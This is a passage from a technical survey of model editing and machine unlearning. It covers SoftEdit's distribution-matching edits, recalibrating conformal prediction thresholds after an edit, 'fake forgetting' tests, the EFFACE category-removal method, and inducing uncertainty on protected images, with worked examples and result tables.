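The method stores each weight change separately and applies it only when a new question is close to the edited one. Qiu and colleagues score how closely two distributions match from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In the example, an edit that gave answer A all the probability would score 0.51. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on ProtoQA, a set of common-sense questions with several answers each.

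| Editor | Edited question | Paraphrase | Related question with different targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning towards one answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning towards the distribution | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| GRACE, adapted to the distribution | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

GRACE, which changes the model's activations near an edited question, matches SoftEdit on that question but does much worse on other questions. Qiu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. This did not help, because different questions needed different corrections and a single constant cannot reorder the answers.

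Even SoftEdit's match is noticeably worse on questions other than the edited one. Its edits also affect more than nearby questions, since the model kept its original answer on only 76% of unrelated questions.

The targets have errors too. For models that process both text and images, Qiu and colleagues used VQAv2, a set of questions about images, each answered by ten people. If six of the ten give the same answer, the 95% interval for the share of people who would give it is 26% to 88%. SoftEdit treats the 60% as exact, so it still makes a point edit, although the target is a distribution. The targets also describe people's answers, which may be wrong.

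### Resetting a conformal threshold

A conformal prediction set is a list of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. For a classifier, the usual score of a label is one minus the probability the model gives it. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold, which the operator chooses using the scores of the true labels in a calibration set.

A threshold chosen before an edit is no longer valid after it, because the edit changes the scores. Suppose the old threshold was 0.80, so a label entered the set if its probability was at least 20%. Before the edit, 90% of true labels met this condition. If the edit makes the model less confident and only 82% of true labels still reach 20%, coverage falls to 82%. If the edit has the opposite effect, coverage is above 90% and the sets are larger than necessary.

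Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025), in *Conformal Unlearning*, point out that the guarantee holds for any parameters, because it comes from the calibration step. An edited model therefore needs only a new calibration, however crude the edit was. For an error target of 10%:

1. Finish the edit, including any choice of settings.
2. Collect 999 fresh examples that played no part in the training or the edit, and use the edited model to compute the score of each true label.
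3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, put every label with a score at or below the threshold in the set.

The position is (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900, calculated in the same way as the run-time limit on attempts. If the new example comes from the same population as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

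As with the run-time limit, the 90% is an average over calibration sets. With any one set of 999 examples, the true coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. The fresh examples can also show whether the old threshold is still usable. If it covers 820 of the 999, its coverage is about 82%, well below the target, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

The guarantee holds on average over new inputs from the population that supplied the calibration examples, but it can fail badly for a small group. If 2% of questions concern edited facts and every prediction set for them misses the true answer, overall coverage is still 90% when coverage on the other questions is 91.8%. A guarantee for the edited facts requires a separate calibration set for them, with at least nine examples for a 10% error target and preferably far more. That set should have only one question per fact, since paraphrases are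 not independent.

The guarantee also does not cover forgotten training examples, because the model learned from them but not from the calibration examples. It does not cover questions that an attacker chooses, either. After another edit, the editor has to recalculate the threshold, but can reuse the same 999 examples if nobody used them to choose the new edit.

Recalibration restores the coverage of the prediction sets but doesn't repair the model's confidence scores. If an edit has made those scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as in Anand's experiments, the new threshold will usually produce larger sets.

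### Forgotten labels that stay in the prediction set

Researchers have also used conformal prediction sets to test unlearning. A common test counts how many forgotten images the model now misclassifies. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether each of those images still had its true label in its prediction set, and called such cases fake forgetting. They used a 95% coverage target, 2,000 calibration images and a network trained on CIFAR-10.

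| Method | Share of training data forgotten | Misclassified forgotten images | True label still in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10% | 431 | 132 (30.6%) |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 10% | 192 | 112 (58.3%) |
| Training on random labels | 10% | 380 | 173 (45.5%) |
| Retraining | 50% | 2,745 | 1,573 (57.3%) |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 50% | 647 | 431 (66.6%) |
| Training on random labels | 50% | 2,625 | 1,795 (68.4%) |

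Shi and colleagues put the average at 54.6%. This share does not measure remaining memory, as the retraining results show. Retraining excludes the forgotten images, yet the retrained model's sets contained the true label for about a third of those it misclassified in one case and more than half in the other. Shi and colleagues accept that retraining is not itself a case of fake forgetting, and conclude that misclassification is a poor measure of forgetting for any method.

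A retrained model's prediction sets should contain most forgotten labels, because a 95% set is meant to contain the true label of 95% of unseen images. In the 10% experiment, the retrained model classified 91.4% of the forgotten images correctly, and its sets contained the true label of 94.1%. So 2.7% of the forgotten images were misclassified but still had their true label in the set. These make up about 31% of the 8.6% that the model misclassified, which accounts for the figure in the table.

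A better test compares coverage on forgotten images with coverage on test images. For the retrained model, coverage was 0.941 on forgotten images and 0.944 on test images. The corresponding figures were 0.994 and 0.951 for fine-tuning, and 0.994 and 0.945 for gradient ascent. With 5,000 forgotten images, the standard error is about 0.003, so fine-tuning and gradient ascent clearly left traces of training on those images.

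Shi and colleagues propose a different score, the coverage divided by the average size of the sets. For forgotten data, a lower score is meant to indicate stronger forgetting, but a method can also lower it by making the model unsure of everything. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, training on random labels gave forgotten images an average of 17.9 labels per set and a score of 0.05. The score for retraining was 0.50. The score cannot exceed 1, since a set that contains the true label has at least one member. One published value is 1.052, so the table contains at least one error.

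The unlearning loss can also include a term that pushes the true label's score above the conformal threshold. With fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, adding this term reduced the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' misclassification rates from 4.8 percentage points to 0.7. If the term is too strong, it will exclude labels from the prediction set that a retrained model would have kept, and an auditor could recognise the edit.

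### Removing a whole category from the sets

Alkhatib and colleagues aim to exclude the true labels of forgotten data from the model's prediction sets. Their definition applies when the forgotten data share some characteristic, such as a class or a user. It requires the set to contain the true label for at least a fraction 1 − α of retained data and to exclude it for at least a fraction β of forgotten data. The later proposal for output control uses the same two rates.

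The two rates limit each other when the calibration set contains both kinds of data. The sets can then miss at most a share α of all true labels. If forgotten data make up a share π of the population, missing a share β of them uses up πβ of this allowance, so

πβ ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the definition can require all forgotten labels to be missing if they make up 5% of the population, but only half of them if they make up 10%. The operator can remove this limit by calibrating on retained data alone, but the coverage guarantee then applies only to that data.

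In their main experiment, Alkhatib and colleagues made a model unlearn five of 100 clusters of similar images, with α = 5%. Their method, EFFACE, trains the model to include retained labels in its prediction sets and exclude forgotten ones. On new images from the forgotten clusters, the sets missed the true label 79% of the time when the unlearning used training images, and 59% when it used separate images. The best results from the other methods were 35% and 56%. Coverage of retained images stayed at 99% or higher. These figures count only sets with at most 50 of the 100 labels, since a set with nearly every label is uninformative.

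The results also show why the test images have to be new. A method called AMN removed the true label for every image used in the unlearning, but for only 21% of new images from the same clusters.

### Confident predictions about deleted images

*Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who posts a photograph of a harmless birthmark, but a file error distorts the image. A model classifies it as melanoma, and an insurer uses the result to refuse cover. Retraining the model without the image would not help if the remaining data led to the same confident prediction.

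The confidence distance measures the problem as the highest predicted probability minus the probability each class would have if all were equally likely. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, models retrained without the protected images still made confident predictions about those images.

Their remedy fine-tunes the model on a weighted sum of two losses. The first is small when predictions for protected images are close to uniform, and the second is the ordinary loss on the remaining data. With a weight of 0.75 on the first loss, the confidence distance on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fell by more than a factor of three, while test accuracy fell by only 0.04%. A threefold reduction can still leave one class clearly more probable than the others. With ten classes, a uniform guess gives each class 10%, so a top probability of 97% has a distance of 0.87. A third of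 that distance corresponds to a top probability of 39%.

The evidence for this result is experimental. Ashiq and colleagues also prove a bound on how far any predicted probability can be from uniform, but it is far too loose at the weight they use. With 45,000 retained images and ten classes, the bound allows a deviation of about 263, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Ashiq and colleagues stress that making a model's predictions uniform on protected images is not unlearning. A retrained model would often be confident about a protected image, and if the image is undistorted, that confidence might be justified. A uniform prediction would then be badly underconfident, and it would also reveal the edit to anyone who compared the model with a retrained one. They note that no model can both hide that an image was used and avoid confident predictions about it, so the operator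 has to choose between the two.
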